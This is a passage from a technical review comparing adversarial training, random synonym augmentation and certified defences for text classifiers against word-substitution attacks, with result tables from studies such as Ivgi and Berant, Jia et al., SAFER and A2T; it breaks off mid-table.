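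It also gave the best robust accuracy on every dataset. Its lead over eight offline random samples was 2.0 points on SST-2, 7.4 on BoolQ and 18.0 on IMDB, so the lead grew with the size of the attack space. Search may matter more when there are more sentences to choose from. Eight random draws can cover most of what an attack could find on SST-2, but only a tiny fraction of it on IMDB (the next section works out how often random draws hit a harmful sentence). Three datasets are too few to establish a pattern, though, and BoolQ also differs from the other two in its task and model.

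The 18-point lead combines the effects of searching and of attacking the current model, which the table roughly separates. Running the same best-first search online instead of offline raised robust accuracy by 0.7 points on SST-2, 6.4 on BoolQ and 24.6 on IMDB. Replacing the worst of 1,000 random draws with best-first search, both online, added 0.4, 2.7 and 10.4 points respectively. These last two methods took similar amounts of time on IMDB, so the extra 10 points there came from choosing queries better.

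Picking the worst of 1,000 draws beat online TextFooler by about one point on each dataset, but took four to ten times as long because it always uses all 1,000 queries, while TextFooler often stops well before that. Online TextFooler is a reasonable compromise between score and time. On IMDB, it took about as long as its offline version and scored 18.4 points higher.

### Tests with attacks that the models had not seen

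These robust accuracies measure resistance to TextFooler and best-first search, the same two attacks that produced training data for the attack-trained models. This gives those models an advantage over the ones trained on random samples, which makes the random samples' offline win on IMDB more convincing. It also weakens the online comparison, because some of best-first search's lead may come from training on an attack that is also used in the test.

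Ivgi and Berant checked this by running four attacks separately on IMDB and BoolQ. One was a genetic attack, adapted from Alzantot and colleagues, which none of the models had trained on. Each cell gives the accuracy after the attack, first on IMDB and then on BoolQ.

| Training | Random sampling | TextFooler | Best-first search | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73.1 / 62.1 | 70.2 / 67.7 | 49.9 / 50.2 | 54.1 / 52.0 |
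| Offline, worst of 1,000 random | 74.8 / 70.9 | 74.7 / 72.0 | 52.9 / 59.4 | 59.1 / 62.0 |
| Offline TextFooler | 67.7 / 71.0 | 77.5 / 75.0 | 52.5 / 61.5 | 56.7 / 63.4 |
| Offline best-first search | 75.4 / 70.9 | 76.9 / 74.8 | 58.6 / 64.7 | 64.1 / 65.2 |
| Online, worst of 1,000 random | 87.0 / 71.5 | 76.4 / 72.6 | 68.5 / 60.1 | 79.6 / 67.5 |
| Online TextFooler | 81.1 / 73.4 | 84.2 / 74.8 | 69.7 / 65.3 | 73.7 / 67.4 |
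| Online best-first search | 87.0 / 75.1 | 84.9 / 76.1 | 79.0 / 69.0 | 81.9 / 70.3 |

Training with online best-first search gave the best or joint-best results against every attack, including the genetic one, so its protection extends beyond the kind of attack used in training. The size of its lead depended on the attack, however. On IMDB, it beat the worst-of-1,000 method by 10.5 points under best-first attacks but by only 2.3 points under the genetic attack.

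Training on a single attack can give a model only narrow protection. On IMDB, offline TextFooler gave the best defence of any offline method against TextFooler, but the model scored only 67.7% against random sampling, worse than the baseline with no robustness training.

Two numbers in the paper conflict. For the online worst-of-1,000 method on BoolQ, the main results give a robust accuracy of 66.0 against TextFooler and best-first search together, but this table gives 60.1 against best-first search alone. Adding a second attack can't raise the score, so the two figures can't describe the same model on the same questions. If 60.1 is right, searching improved robust accuracy on BoolQ by at least 8.6 points, rather than the 2.7 points the main results imply.

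The table has no row for random samples chosen without the model. The nearest substitute is the offline worst-of-1,000 method, which protected against the genetic attack better than offline TextFooler did on IMDB and slightly worse on BoolQ.

All four attacks also draw on the same neighbour lists as the training data, so the table doesn't test attackers that use other words. Other papers suggest that protection drops in that case. *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2024) cites earlier findings that adversarial training works much less well when the test attack uses different synonyms from the training attack. In *SCAT* (2023), models trained on synonym swaps without an attack had the same weakness. They resisted TextFooler well but were weak against BERT-Attack, which takes its replacements from BERT's predictions.

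### Fresh random swaps

Ivgi and Berant did not test the obvious method of drawing new random swaps on every pass through the data, without using the model to choose them. Testing it would show how much of the online gain comes from training on new sentences and how much from attacking. The method would also take little compute, since it needs no model queries.

Wang and Wang (2020) tested a similar approach in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*. On each training pass, their method replaces a random share of the words in every text with random synonyms. The altered text replaces the original, so the dataset doesn't grow. They compared it with offline training on examples from PWWS, a greedy attack that uses WordNet synonyms. The models were LSTMs and a convolutional network, both older and smaller than BERT.

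Training on random swaps protected the model far better than training on attack examples. Under the PWWS attack, an LSTM's accuracy on IMDB was 26.3% after ordinary training, 29.3% after training on attack examples and 82.2% after training on random swaps. On AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, the three figures were 63.0%, 72.8% and 84.2%.

Most of that margin probably has little to do with the training data. Wang and Wang generated attack examples for only 10% of each dataset but applied random swaps to every text in the other arm. More importantly, their method also swaps words at random when the finished model classifies a text, which removes some of the attacker's chosen words before they reach the classifier.

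Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, help show how much this second step can do. They took a BERT model without robustness training, made eight randomly altered versions of each input and added up the model's outputs. This cut TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 10.3% on AG News and from 90.5% to 6.1% on Yelp, but it also lowered clean accuracy on AG News from 94.6% to 87.9%. Random swaps at test time can therefore defeat most such attacks without robustness training, and Wang and Wang did not test a model that used random swaps only in training.

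### Nobody has tested closest swaps

The random-swap training tested so far draws replacements from a word's whole neighbour set. No published study appears to have compared a model trained on closest swaps with one trained on attacks. Berger and colleagues' results make closest swaps look promising, but their study used them only as attacks.

The study that comes closest to testing this question is on machine translation. In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) attacked translation models with three kinds of word replacement. One kind allowed only a word's 10 nearest neighbours in the embedding space, but the attack used the model's gradient to choose among them rather than taking the closest word. The researchers trained only on the other two kinds, which were replacements from the whole vocabulary and misspellings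 made by swapping letters.

Their training results do show that the type of replacement matters. They measured the percentage of a translation's quality score lost to a misspelling attack. For French to English, the loss was 23.6% for the ordinary model, 15.7% after training on misspellings and 25.7% after training on unrestricted replacements. Both kinds of replacement came from the model's gradient, but only training on misspellings made the model more robust to misspellings.

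Closest swaps would probably train a model less well than random ones, because they give each replaceable word two options instead of M + 1. In the earlier example, the training data would repeatedly replace "perfect" with "flawless" but never with "spotless", the word that fooled the classifier. The difference would shrink under strict constraints, which leave few neighbours to choose from.

Hauser and colleagues went in the opposite direction and deliberately favoured distant neighbours, because they had found that attacks do so too. Their training method allows any replacement v for a word w whose cosine similarity to w is above 0.5, and picks it with a probability proportional to

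1 − cos(w, v)

A neighbour with a similarity of 0.5 is five times as likely to be chosen as one with 0.9. This training cut TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG News and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp, with almost no change in clean accuracy. The method uses gradients to decide which words to replace, so it is not fully random. The experiment did not include training on close neighbours or on attacks for comparison, so it can't show whether the preference for distant words helped.

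### Related results since 2022

No one seems to have directly replicated Ivgi and Berant's experiment either. The October 2026 survey *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* describes a related choice between adversarial training and a penalty on models whose output changes under random perturbations. It rates the penalty as usually requiring less computation but possibly less effective against targeted attacks. That agrees with the online results of 2021 but adds no new comparison.

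Two later experiments address this question indirectly. In one of them, *Less is More*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked for a simple rule that would pick the same sort of words as an attack. In 93.5% of the successful examples from six attacks, the word pairs were rarer on average than those in the original text. For instance, replacing "impressed" with "stunning" created word pairs that never occur in the training data.

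They then trained models with this rule in place of the model's gradient. In both versions, the altered input is a weighted mixture of the vectors of a word's synonyms. The usual method adjusts the weights to increase the model's loss, while their method shifts the weights towards synonyms that form rare pairs. Averaged over three models and three attacks, robust accuracy on IMDB was 10.7% for ordinary training, 68.2% with gradients and 69.3% with word-pair counts. The corresponding figures on AG News were 59.1%, 86.1% and 85.5%. The counts are updated during training to include the altered texts, so once a pair has appeared often, it is no longer rare and the method switches to others. This gives the method some of the benefit of an online attack without using the model to choose the words.

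Lu and colleagues also compared random augmentation with offline examples chosen for rare sequences of one to four words. Rare pairs worked best against PWWS on AG News. Protection fell with longer sequences because almost any replacement creates a rare four-word sequence, so the choice becomes nearly random. The choice of replacements therefore mattered, even though a table of word counts was enough to find good ones.

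The other experiment compared attacks with paraphrases. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (2022), Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues trained BERT on two kinds of data generated without using the model being trained. Back-translation translates a text into another language and back. SSMBA hides some of the words and has a masked language model fill them in. They compared the resulting models with ones trained on online attacks, namely BERT-Attack and two versions of A2T (Yoo and Qi's attack). The table gives the average success rate of four test attacks, where lower is better, and the fine-tuning time in minutes. MR is a set of film-review sentences.

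| Training | MR: attack success / minutes | IMDB: attack success / minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.0% / 38 | 63.8% / 79 |
| SSMBA | 60.3% / 46 | 61.0% / 113 |
| Back-translation | 56.5% / 66 | 41.6% / 211 |
| A2T | 56.1% / 449 | 59.5% / 1,601 |
| A2T with masked-model replacements | 57.2% / 505 | 49.2% / 1,494 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.1% / 462 | 52.6% / 1,495 |

Altinisik and colleagues conclude that training on attacks makes models more robust than augmentation without attacks. Their averages support this for SSMBA but not for back-translation. Back-translation came within half a point of the best attack-trained model on MR and clearly beat all of them on IMDB, with about a seventh of the fine-tuning time, but the times may not include translation. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that long reviews make it easier to produce good and varied paraphrases. Yoo and Qi had also found that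 both kinds of augmentation can improve robustness, though they sometimes reduced it on a small dataset such as MR.

Back-translation rewrites whole sentences, so its success is weak evidence about single-word swaps, and neither study tested training on random synonym swaps. It does show that training on examples not designed to fool a model can make it more robust to word-swap attacks, even compared with models trained on attacks generated throughout training.

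## Why do random swaps miss the worst combinations?

Random swaps miss the worst combinations because those combinations are rare. A long review has so many possible altered versions that a few random draws will seldom include one that fools the model. Random swaps also train the model to lower its average loss across the altered versions of a text, whereas robustness depends on its highest loss.

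For a sentence x with the label y, training on random swaps lowers

the average of L(θ, x′, y) over all x′ in S(x)

and worst-case training lowers

the maximum of L(θ, x′, y) over all x′ in S(x).

A model that correctly labels 999 of every 1,000 altered versions of a review has a low average loss, but an attacker can still fool it by finding a version it mislabels. S(x) usually contains too many sentences to compute the maximum loss exactly. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020) describes two ways to approximate it. One is to search for a sentence with a high loss, as attacks do, and the other is to calculate an upper bound on the loss for all the sentences at once.

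### The odds of drawing a harmful sentence

Call a sentence in the attack space harmful if the model mislabels it, and let p be the share of harmful sentences. A random draw misses them with probability 1 − p, and K independent draws all miss with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of drawing at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.001, eight samples have a 0.8% chance of including a harmful sentence, and a thousand have a 63% chance. It takes 693 samples to reach a 50% chance.

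The probability that a random draw finds a failing combination can easily be as low as 0.001. Suppose each replaceable word has three neighbours, and the model fails only when five particular words are each swapped for a particular neighbour. If each word is equally likely to stay the same or become any of its neighbours, a draw gets all five right with probability (1/4)^5, or 1 in 1,024. For a combination of ten words, the probability is about one in a million, and a thousand draws would have only about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

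Ivgi and Berant's results suggest that p, the chance that a random draw is harmful, is often below 0.001 on IMDB. With 2,000 queries per review, best-first search lowered their ordinary classifier's accuracy by 23 points more than random sampling did, so random sampling missed a harmful version of at least 23% of the reviews. If p had been 0.001 for those reviews, 2,000 draws would have found a harmful version 86% of the time.

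Combinations can also be harmful when no single swap matters much. Suppose a review has 100 replaceable words and the correct label leads by a score of 5. Each word has one neighbour that raises the lead by 0.1 and one that lowers it by 0.1. If we replace every word at random, the effects mostly cancel out, and the lead disappears about once in 3.5 million draws. An attacker who always picks the damaging neighbour lowers the lead by 10. In real networks, the effect of one swap depends on the others, but the same cancellation makes random swaps look safer than chosen ones.

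### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only harmful sentences, but a model can also learn from harmless ones. If many training reviews contain "rendition" in place of "performance", the model can learn to treat the two words alike, even in combinations it has never seen. In the example above, this would shrink the effect of each swap, and once that effect fell below 0.05, even the worst combination could not flip the label.

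This kind of generalisation must explain much of the benefit of random swaps. In Ivgi and Berant's experiments, training on eight random samples per review raised robust accuracy on IMDB by almost 20 points, although the samples covered only a tiny fraction of the attack space. K also counts the samples for only one review. With 25,000 training reviews and eight samples each, the training data would still contain about 200 harmful sentences at p = 0.001.

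### Training on a bound instead of a sample

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues measured how far this generalisation goes when the attacker may change every word. The median IMDB review then had 10^31 altered versions, and the maximum was 10^271. Under a genetic attack, their convolutional network scored 8% after ordinary training, 35% after training with four random samples per review, and 75% after training with interval bound propagation.

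1. Put a box around each word. Take the vectors of the word and all its permitted neighbours, and record the lowest and highest value in each coordinate. The resulting box contains every vector that a swap could produce, along with many points that match no word.
2. Pass the boxes through the network. Each layer receives a range for every input and returns a range for every output. If a unit computes 2a − 3b + 1, with a between 0 and 1 and b between 0.2 and 0.5, its output lies between −0.5 and 2.4. For an activation function that only rises, it is enough to apply the function to both ends of the range.
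3. Combine the final ranges in the worst way, with the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest for its rivals. If the correct label still wins, no combination of swaps can change the prediction. This is a certificate.
4. Train the network to improve that worst case. The training objective is (1 − κ) times the ordinary loss plus κ times the upper bound on the loss, where κ sets the balance between them.

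The boxes start at zero size and grow during training, because using full-sized boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy by five points. The network also has to learn a transformation of the word vectors that makes neighbours fit into tight boxes. Without this transformation, the convolutional network reached at most 52.2% certified accuracy on the development data.

Jia and colleagues tested a bag-of-words model, a convolutional network and an LSTM on IMDB. The bag-of-words model averages the word vectors and ignores their order. On SNLI, they tested a bag-of-words model and an attention model that compares the words of the two sentences. Each cell gives the accuracy under the genetic attack and then the certified accuracy, so true robust accuracy lies between the two.

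| Training | IMDB: bag of words | IMDB: convolutional | IMDB: LSTM | SNLI: bag of words | SNLI: attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.6 / 0.8 | 7.9 / 0.1 | 6.9 / 0.0 | 40.5 / 2.3 | 40.3 / 1.4 |
| 4 random samples | 34.6 / 3.5 | 35.2 / 0.3 | 33.0 / 0.0 | 68.5 / 7.7 | 70.8 / 1.4 |
| Interval bound propagation | 70.5 / 68.9 | 75.0 / 74.2 | 64.7 / 63.0 | 75.0 / 72.7 | 73.7 / 72.4 |

Training on random samples works much better on SNLI, where it comes within three to seven points of the bound-trained models. SNLI sentences are short, and the attacker could change only one sentence in each pair, so there were far fewer combinations to miss. On IMDB, training with anywhere from 1 to 64 random samples per review did not produce high robustness.

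They also counted how many words the genetic attack had to change to cause an error. With bound training, the attack either succeeded after a couple of changes or failed altogether. Training on random samples did not prevent the errors that needed many changes. This would fit if random swaps teach a model more about individual words than about bad combinations.

Bound training lowered the convolutional network's clean accuracy on IMDB from 89% to 81% and made each pass over the data take two to four times as long. A simpler method would give every group of linked neighbours a single shared vector. This would guarantee that the model treats them identically, but it would destroy too much meaning, because chains of neighbours would merge 19,122 of the 50,000 words into one group that contains "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

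### Checking every combination

Jia and colleagues did not train on attacks, so their experiment doesn't show how well training on examples found by search would have worked. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) included that comparison and kept the attack spaces small enough to check every altered version of a text. It allowed up to three synonym swaps or three typos in a short film review, and up to two typos in a news article. A film review had at most 5,136 versions with synonym swaps and up to 1.4 million with typos.

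Small convolutional networks were trained either on random alterations or on fresh examples from HotFlip, an attack that uses the model's gradient. Each table cell gives the accuracy under HotFlip, followed by the share of inputs for which the model labels every permitted version correctly.

| Training | Film reviews, synonyms | Film reviews, typos | AG News, typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.3 / 69.8 | 36.5 / 10.3 | 75.4 / 65.1 |
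| Random alterations | 72.7 / 71.6 | 37.8 / 13.7 | 77.5 / 72.0 |
| HotFlip examples | 76.8 / 74.6 | 74.9 / 25.8 | 85.5 / 81.6 |
| Interval bound propagation | 77.2 / 76.5 | 73.1 / 73.1 | 87.1 / 87.1 |

A searched attack approximates the maximum better than a random draw does. Training on attack examples beats training on random ones by 3.0 points for synonyms and by about 10 to 12 points for typos, which allow many more combinations. But HotFlip also misses most of the worst typo combinations in film reviews. The model trained on its examples scores 74.9% against HotFlip itself but only 25.8% when the researchers check every version.

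### Why the bounds loosen in transformers

The ranges always contain the true values, but they may be far too wide because interval arithmetic ignores how quantities depend on each other. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but subtracting the range from itself gives anything from −1 to 1. This excess width builds up from layer to layer. Huang and colleagues used networks with only a few layers and expected their bounds to be looser in deeper ones.

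Self-attention, the central operation in a transformer, makes this worse. It multiplies word representations together, turns the products into weights, and multiplies other representations by those weights. When both factors are uncertain, the uncertainty grows. For example, two numbers between 0.9 and 1.1 have a product between 0.81 and 1.21, a range twice as wide. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) identifies such interactions and each position's dependence on the others as key difficulties.

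Later methods calculate tighter bounds, but *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) still left tight bounds on these products to future work. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) points out that the usefulness of such a method depends on how close its lower bound is to the real gap between the labels' scores. If the bound is too loose, the method can't certify a model even when the model is robust. Researchers are still working on the problem for BERT-style models, as in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026).

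### Growth bounds

A newer approach limits how fast a network's output can change. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, calculate a matrix M in which each entry M_ij is at least as large as the derivative of output i with respect to input coordinate j, anywhere in the permitted region. If a swap shifts the input by δ, output i can then move by at most

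Σ_j M_ij |δ_j|

Training adds the sum of the entries of M to the loss, so the network learns to change its output less when its input changes in any way. The researchers derived M for LSTMs, convolutional networks and S4, a model that reads text through a linear recurrence. For a bidirectional LSTM on IMDB, each pass over the data took 25 seconds, compared with almost five minutes for interval bound propagation.

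The 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" they report on IMDB is the accuracy of their LSTM and convolutional networks under a particle-swarm attack. It isn't the share of reviews whose labels the inequality guarantees, so it isn't comparable with the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues certified.

In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) add a penalty on second derivatives, which measure how quickly the network's sensitivity changes. They describe the resulting guarantee as tighter, but their inequality keeps the whole first-order term and adds a second-order one. Because M already covers every point in the region, the extra term can only widen the guaranteed range. The penalty may still help in practice by making the network smoother.

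The 2026 paper's headline result is 90.7% certified accuracy for a convolutional network on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions sorted into ten topics. This is also accuracy under a particle-swarm attack, counting only questions the network got right before the attack. Clean accuracy was 63.3%, so the network got about 57% of all questions right under attack. The same comparison lists 67.3% for the 2025 method, which matches a figure in the 2025 paper. That paper describes attacks on randomly sampled test questions, without this filter. If we convert all the 2026 results to accuracy over all test examples, the 2026 method scores below the 2025 method in all twelve combinations of model, dataset and attack.

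### When random swaps are the right training data

Average loss is the right training target if the finished classifier also averages over random swaps. A smoothed classifier makes many randomly swapped copies of its input, labels each copy and returns the most common label. It only needs to be right on most copies, so random swaps are a natural way to train it. The random substitution defence in the previous section uses the same kind of vote but doesn't certify that its predictions are robust.

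*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) shows how to turn the vote into a certificate. The method replaces each word with a random member of its swap set, which holds up to 100 nearby words. An attacker who replaces "perfect" with "flawless" changes the swap set for that position, but the old and new sets share many words, so most of the random copies could have come from either sentence.

For each word, let q be the smallest share of its swap set that it has in common with any of its permitted synonyms. If the attacker may change R words, multiply the R lowest values of q and subtract the product from 1. The result, Q, is the most that any label's share of the vote can change. The correct label is safe if

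(its share of the vote) − (the runner-up's share) − 2Q > 0

The factor of 2 accounts for attacks that move votes from the correct label to the runner-up. Suppose the vote is 90% to 10% and every q is 0.99. Changing 50 words gives Q = 1 − 0.99^50 = 0.395, so 2Q is 0.79, just below the margin of 0.80, and the correct label is safe. With 51 words, 2Q exceeds the margin and the certificate fails.

This calculation doesn't use the network's internals, so it works for BERT. The method estimates the vote from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99%. Ye and colleagues also prove that no tighter bound is possible from the vote shares alone.

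When every word could be attacked, their convolutional network had a certified accuracy of 81.16% on IMDB, compared with 79.74% for interval bound propagation. BERT reached 87.35%. On a set of Amazon reviews, certified accuracy was only 24.92%, but this was still higher than the 14.00% of the better of two bound-trained models.

The size of the swap set strongly affects accuracy. With 20 words per set, the convolutional network's certified accuracy on IMDB was 65.58%, because small sets overlap less. Clean accuracy fell from 88% to 68% with 1,000 words per set, because the sets contained so many poor replacements.

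A certificate is valid only for the synonym sets used to compute it. Bouri and Saoud list BERT with SAFER at 9.5% accuracy on IMDB against TextFooler, slightly below the 10.3% for undefended BERT. Their TextFooler attack used its default neighbours, many of which are probably outside SAFER's synonym sets.

### Sampling between synonyms

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, also found that plain random swaps with a vote can fail badly. Their own method replaces each word's vector with a random mixture,

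Σ_j β_j x_j

where the x_j are the vectors of the word and its synonyms, and the weights β_j are positive and add up to 1. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random proportions. One setting puts nearly all the weight on a single word, like an ordinary swap, and another blends the synonyms almost evenly.

During training, the mixtures also include neighbours of neighbours, at less than half the expected weight. The method then follows the gradient to mixtures with a higher loss and trains on those too, so it combines random sampling with search. At test time it draws 16 mixtures and averages the predictions. The table gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under a genetic attack on IMDB.

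| Training | Bag of words | Convolutional | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9 / 0.4 | 90.2 / 2.0 | 89.8 / 0.0 |
| Random swaps, with a vote | 89.7 / 9.2 | 88.9 / 13.3 | 89.7 / 8.1 |
| Attack examples | 86.4 / 77.2 | 87.0 / 72.0 | 85.6 / 32.0 |
| Interval bound propagation | 79.6 / 66.9 | 79.6 / 70.9 | 76.8 / 64.3 |
| Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble | 86.6 / 77.2 | 87.9 / 76.5 | 88.2 / 77.2 |

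How well random swaps work depends on the strength of the attack. With BERT on SNLI, random swaps with a vote did slightly better than the Dirichlet method against the greedy PWWS attack (72.7% vs. 71.7%), but much worse against the genetic attack (27.0% vs. 61.6%).

The 13.3% in the table is hard to reconcile with the 81.16% that Ye and colleagues certified for a convolutional network on the same reviews. The permitted synonyms differ, but the sets from which random swaps were drawn may explain more of the gap. Zhou and colleagues drew swaps from about eight neighbours per word, whereas SAFER used up to 100. When Zhou and colleagues removed the neighbours of neighbours from their method, its accuracy under the genetic attack fell by 45.0 points. Removing the gradient search lowered accuracy by 34.6 points, and removing the vote lowered it by only 9.4. These drops were measured under attack,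 and the method provides no certificate.

Smoothing can also certify models whose internals are secret. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) applied it to ChatGPT-3.5, making 1,000 altered copies of each text with synonyms from WordNet and embeddings. Before counting the votes, they discarded copies whose meaning strayed from that of the main group. They certified the predictions at 95% confidence against changes to an average of 1.58 words in SST-2 and 3.51 in AG News. But a language model first cut each text down to its most important words, and the certificate applies to that shortened version. It doesn't cover a swap in the original text that changes which words the model keeps.

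## Which parts of an attack make its examples useful for training?

There is direct evidence that the set of words an attack may use and how often the attack is rerun as the model changes both affect how useful its examples are for training. Choosing replacements that raise the model's loss also seems to help, though simple word counts can replace the loss with little effect on protection. Whether searching longer helps depends on the kind of attack. No published experiment appears to show whether it matters how an attack picks the positions to change.

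Most papers change several parts of an attack at once, which makes it hard to tell which part matters. The most useful studies simplify one part and check whether training on the resulting examples still protects a model.

### A2T, a cheaper attack built for training

Yoo and Qi designed their attack, A2T (short for "Attacking to Training"), to make online augmentation affordable. The training procedure works as follows.

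1. Train the model on the clean data for one pass.
2. Shuffle the data and attack the examples one at a time, using the current model. Rank each example's words by the size of the loss gradient at their vectors.
3. Go down the ranking and replace words with neighbours from the counter-fitted embedding. Reject a replacement if it has a different part of speech, or if DistilBERT judges that the sentence has drifted too far from the original.
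4. Keep the altered sentence if it fools the model and discard it otherwise. Stop when the successes equal 20% of the training set, or when the data run out.
5. Train for one pass on the clean data plus the successes, then return to step 2. Yoo and Qi do this three times.

TextFooler took 17,268 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews. Ranking words by gradient instead of by deletion cut this to 8,760 seconds. A2T, Yoo and Qi's attack, combines gradient ranking with a lighter sentence-similarity model and took 5,988 seconds, so the ranking accounts for about three quarters of the time saved. Yoo and Qi didn't train a model on TextFooler's examples, so we don't know whether the faster ranking makes the training data worse. They didn't train on random swaps either.

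The 20% target gets harder to meet as the model becomes more robust. On IMDB, it requires 4,000 successful attacks from 20,000 reviews. The attack fools an ordinary BERT model 42.9% of the time, so the first round should need about 9,300 attempts. It fools the finished model only 12.7% of the time, and at that rate all 20,000 reviews would yield about 2,500 examples. Yoo and Qi also tried other targets, up to 100%, and found that the choice made little difference, possibly because targets above about 43% were out of reach.

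### The words an attack may use

A2T-MLM is a variant of A2T that keeps the ranking and the filters but takes its replacements from BERT's predictions instead of the embedding, so comparing the two shows the effect of the source of the replacements. Each cell below gives the success rate of the A2T attack and then of the A2T-MLM attack against BERT, so lower is better. The table also includes the two kinds of augmentation that don't use attacks: SSMBA, which hides and refills words, and back-translation.

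| Training | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.9 / 76.6 | 20.9 / 37.7 | 25.4 / 47.1 | 53.3 / 77.9 |
| A2T | 12.7 / 61.7 | 13.2 / 33.2 | 11.5 / 42.5 | 15.6 / 76.7 |
| A2T-MLM | 34.5 / 48.3 | 18.9 / 24.7 | 21.0 / 27.9 | 47.2 / 37.1 |
| SSMBA | 29.5 / 59.6 | 21.1 / 36.2 | 23.3 / 44.8 | 51.0 / 76.9 |
| Back-translation | 33.1 / 68.8 | 19.2 / 36.3 | 24.0 / 46.8 | 48.3 / 77.3 |

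Training on an attack protects a model well against that attack but much less against a closely related one. On SNLI, A2T training cuts the A2T attack's success rate from 53.3% to 15.6% but barely changes that of A2T-MLM. Both attacks use the same search, so most of the protection must be specific to the replacement words the model saw in training.

Attack examples lose most of their lead over ordinary augmentation when the replacement words in training and testing come from different sources. On IMDB, the ordinary augmentation method SSMBA protects better than A2T training against the A2T-MLM attack, and better than A2T-MLM training against the A2T attack. On the other three datasets, attack examples keep a lead of at most a few points.

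Results against other attacks are mixed. A2T training lowered TextFooler's success rate against BERT from 85.0% to 66.0% on IMDB, but only from 91.6% to 90.6% on MR, and raised it from 55.9% to 57.9% on Yelp. Both attacks use the counter-fitted embedding, but A2T applies stricter limits, so its examples probably cover only some of the changes TextFooler can make. A2T training can also help against an attack that uses a different source of words. On IMDB, it lowered the success rate of a particle-swarm attack that uses HowNet from 43.8% to 16.5% against BERT.

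Altinisik and colleagues repeated some of these tests with a smaller BERT model and got the opposite result on IMDB. A2T training raised TextFooler's success rate from 80.6% to 86.5%, while A2T-MLM training lowered it to 65.3%. In Yoo and Qi's experiment, A2T-MLM training had raised the rate to 88.2%. Neither paper explains the difference, so it is unclear whether training on either attack helps against TextFooler. Back-translation, which Yoo and Qi did not test against TextFooler, lowered the rate to 45.9% in the tests by Altinisik and colleagues.

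### Choosing replacements by gradient

An attack can also use the gradient to choose the replacement itself. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method against Synonym Substitution*, give each candidate v for a word w the score

(v − w) · ∇L

where v and w stand for the words' vectors and ∇L is the gradient of the loss at w. The score estimates how much the swap would raise the loss, on the assumption that the loss is roughly a straight line over such a short distance. Suppose the gradient at "perfect" is (2, −1). A move of (0.1, 0.1) to "flawless" scores 0.1, and a move of (0.3, −0.2) to "spotless" scores 0.8, so the attack prefers "spotless".

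The attack computes this score for every candidate at every position, makes the swap with the highest score, and repeats until the predicted label changes or the attack reaches its limit. One backward pass through the network scores all the candidates, so the attack doesn't need a separate query for each. Wang and colleagues report that their attack is about 20 times faster than earlier ones and about as successful.

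This speed let them generate attacks on every training example against the current version of the model. Their training objective also penalises differences between the model's scores for the original and altered sentences. The resulting models were more robust, but the method changes which positions are attacked, which replacement words are used, the schedule and the loss function together, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one of them.

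### Word counts in place of the gradient

The word-count experiment by Lu and colleagues separates the choice of replacement words from the other parts of an attack. It builds on their finding that attacks tend to create rare word pairs. Successful examples also lowered the average frequency of single words in 91% of cases, of three-word sequences in 87% and of four-word sequences in 73%. The figure drops for longer sequences because most of them never occur in the training data, before or after the swap.

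Their training method, which mixes the vectors of each word's synonyms, handles a training text as follows:

1. Start with random weights.
2. Run the model on the mixture and record how its parameters should change to reduce the error.
3. Add the mixture's word sequences to the table of counts.
4. Shift weight towards synonyms that form rare sequences, and return to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, update the model with the sum of the recorded changes.

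To score "rendition" as a replacement for "performance" in "Perfect performance by the actor", the method adds the counts of "perfect rendition" and "rendition by". Candidates with lower scores get more weight. The comparison method differs only in step 4, where it follows the gradient of the loss, so the experiment isolates the effect of the rule for choosing replacements.

As noted in the earlier section on random swaps, pair counts and gradients gave average robust accuracies within about a point of each other. Single-word counts averaged 0.4 points below gradients on IMDB and 1.7 below on AG News. Results varied by model. On IMDB, pair counts beat gradients by 2.5 to 5.9 points for BERT, depending on the attack, but lost by 0.4 to 1.8 for the LSTM. Counts also reduced clean accuracy less on IMDB, where the convolutional network scored 87.6% with pair counts and 83.8% with gradients.

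Lu and colleagues found that training with gradients also adds rarer sequences to the training data, so the two rules may often favour the same words. But the mixture experiment had no version with random weights, so it's hard to say how much either rule adds. The Dirichlet method in the previous section did much worse without its gradient search, which suggests that the choice of words does matter, even if the model's loss isn't the only good way to make it.

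### Replacements from a masked model, without an attack

A method that never searches for the classifier's mistakes can match attack examples as training data. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Virtual Data Augmentation*, use a masked language model to estimate how likely each word in its vocabulary is at a given position, add random noise to these probabilities, and mix the words' vectors in the resulting proportions. They draw new noise for every batch and penalise the classifier if its output for the mixture differs from its output for the original.

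They compared this with offline attack examples on MR and on MRPC, a set of sentence pairs, some of which mean the same thing. They used BERT-Attack as the test attack.

| Training | MR | MRPC |
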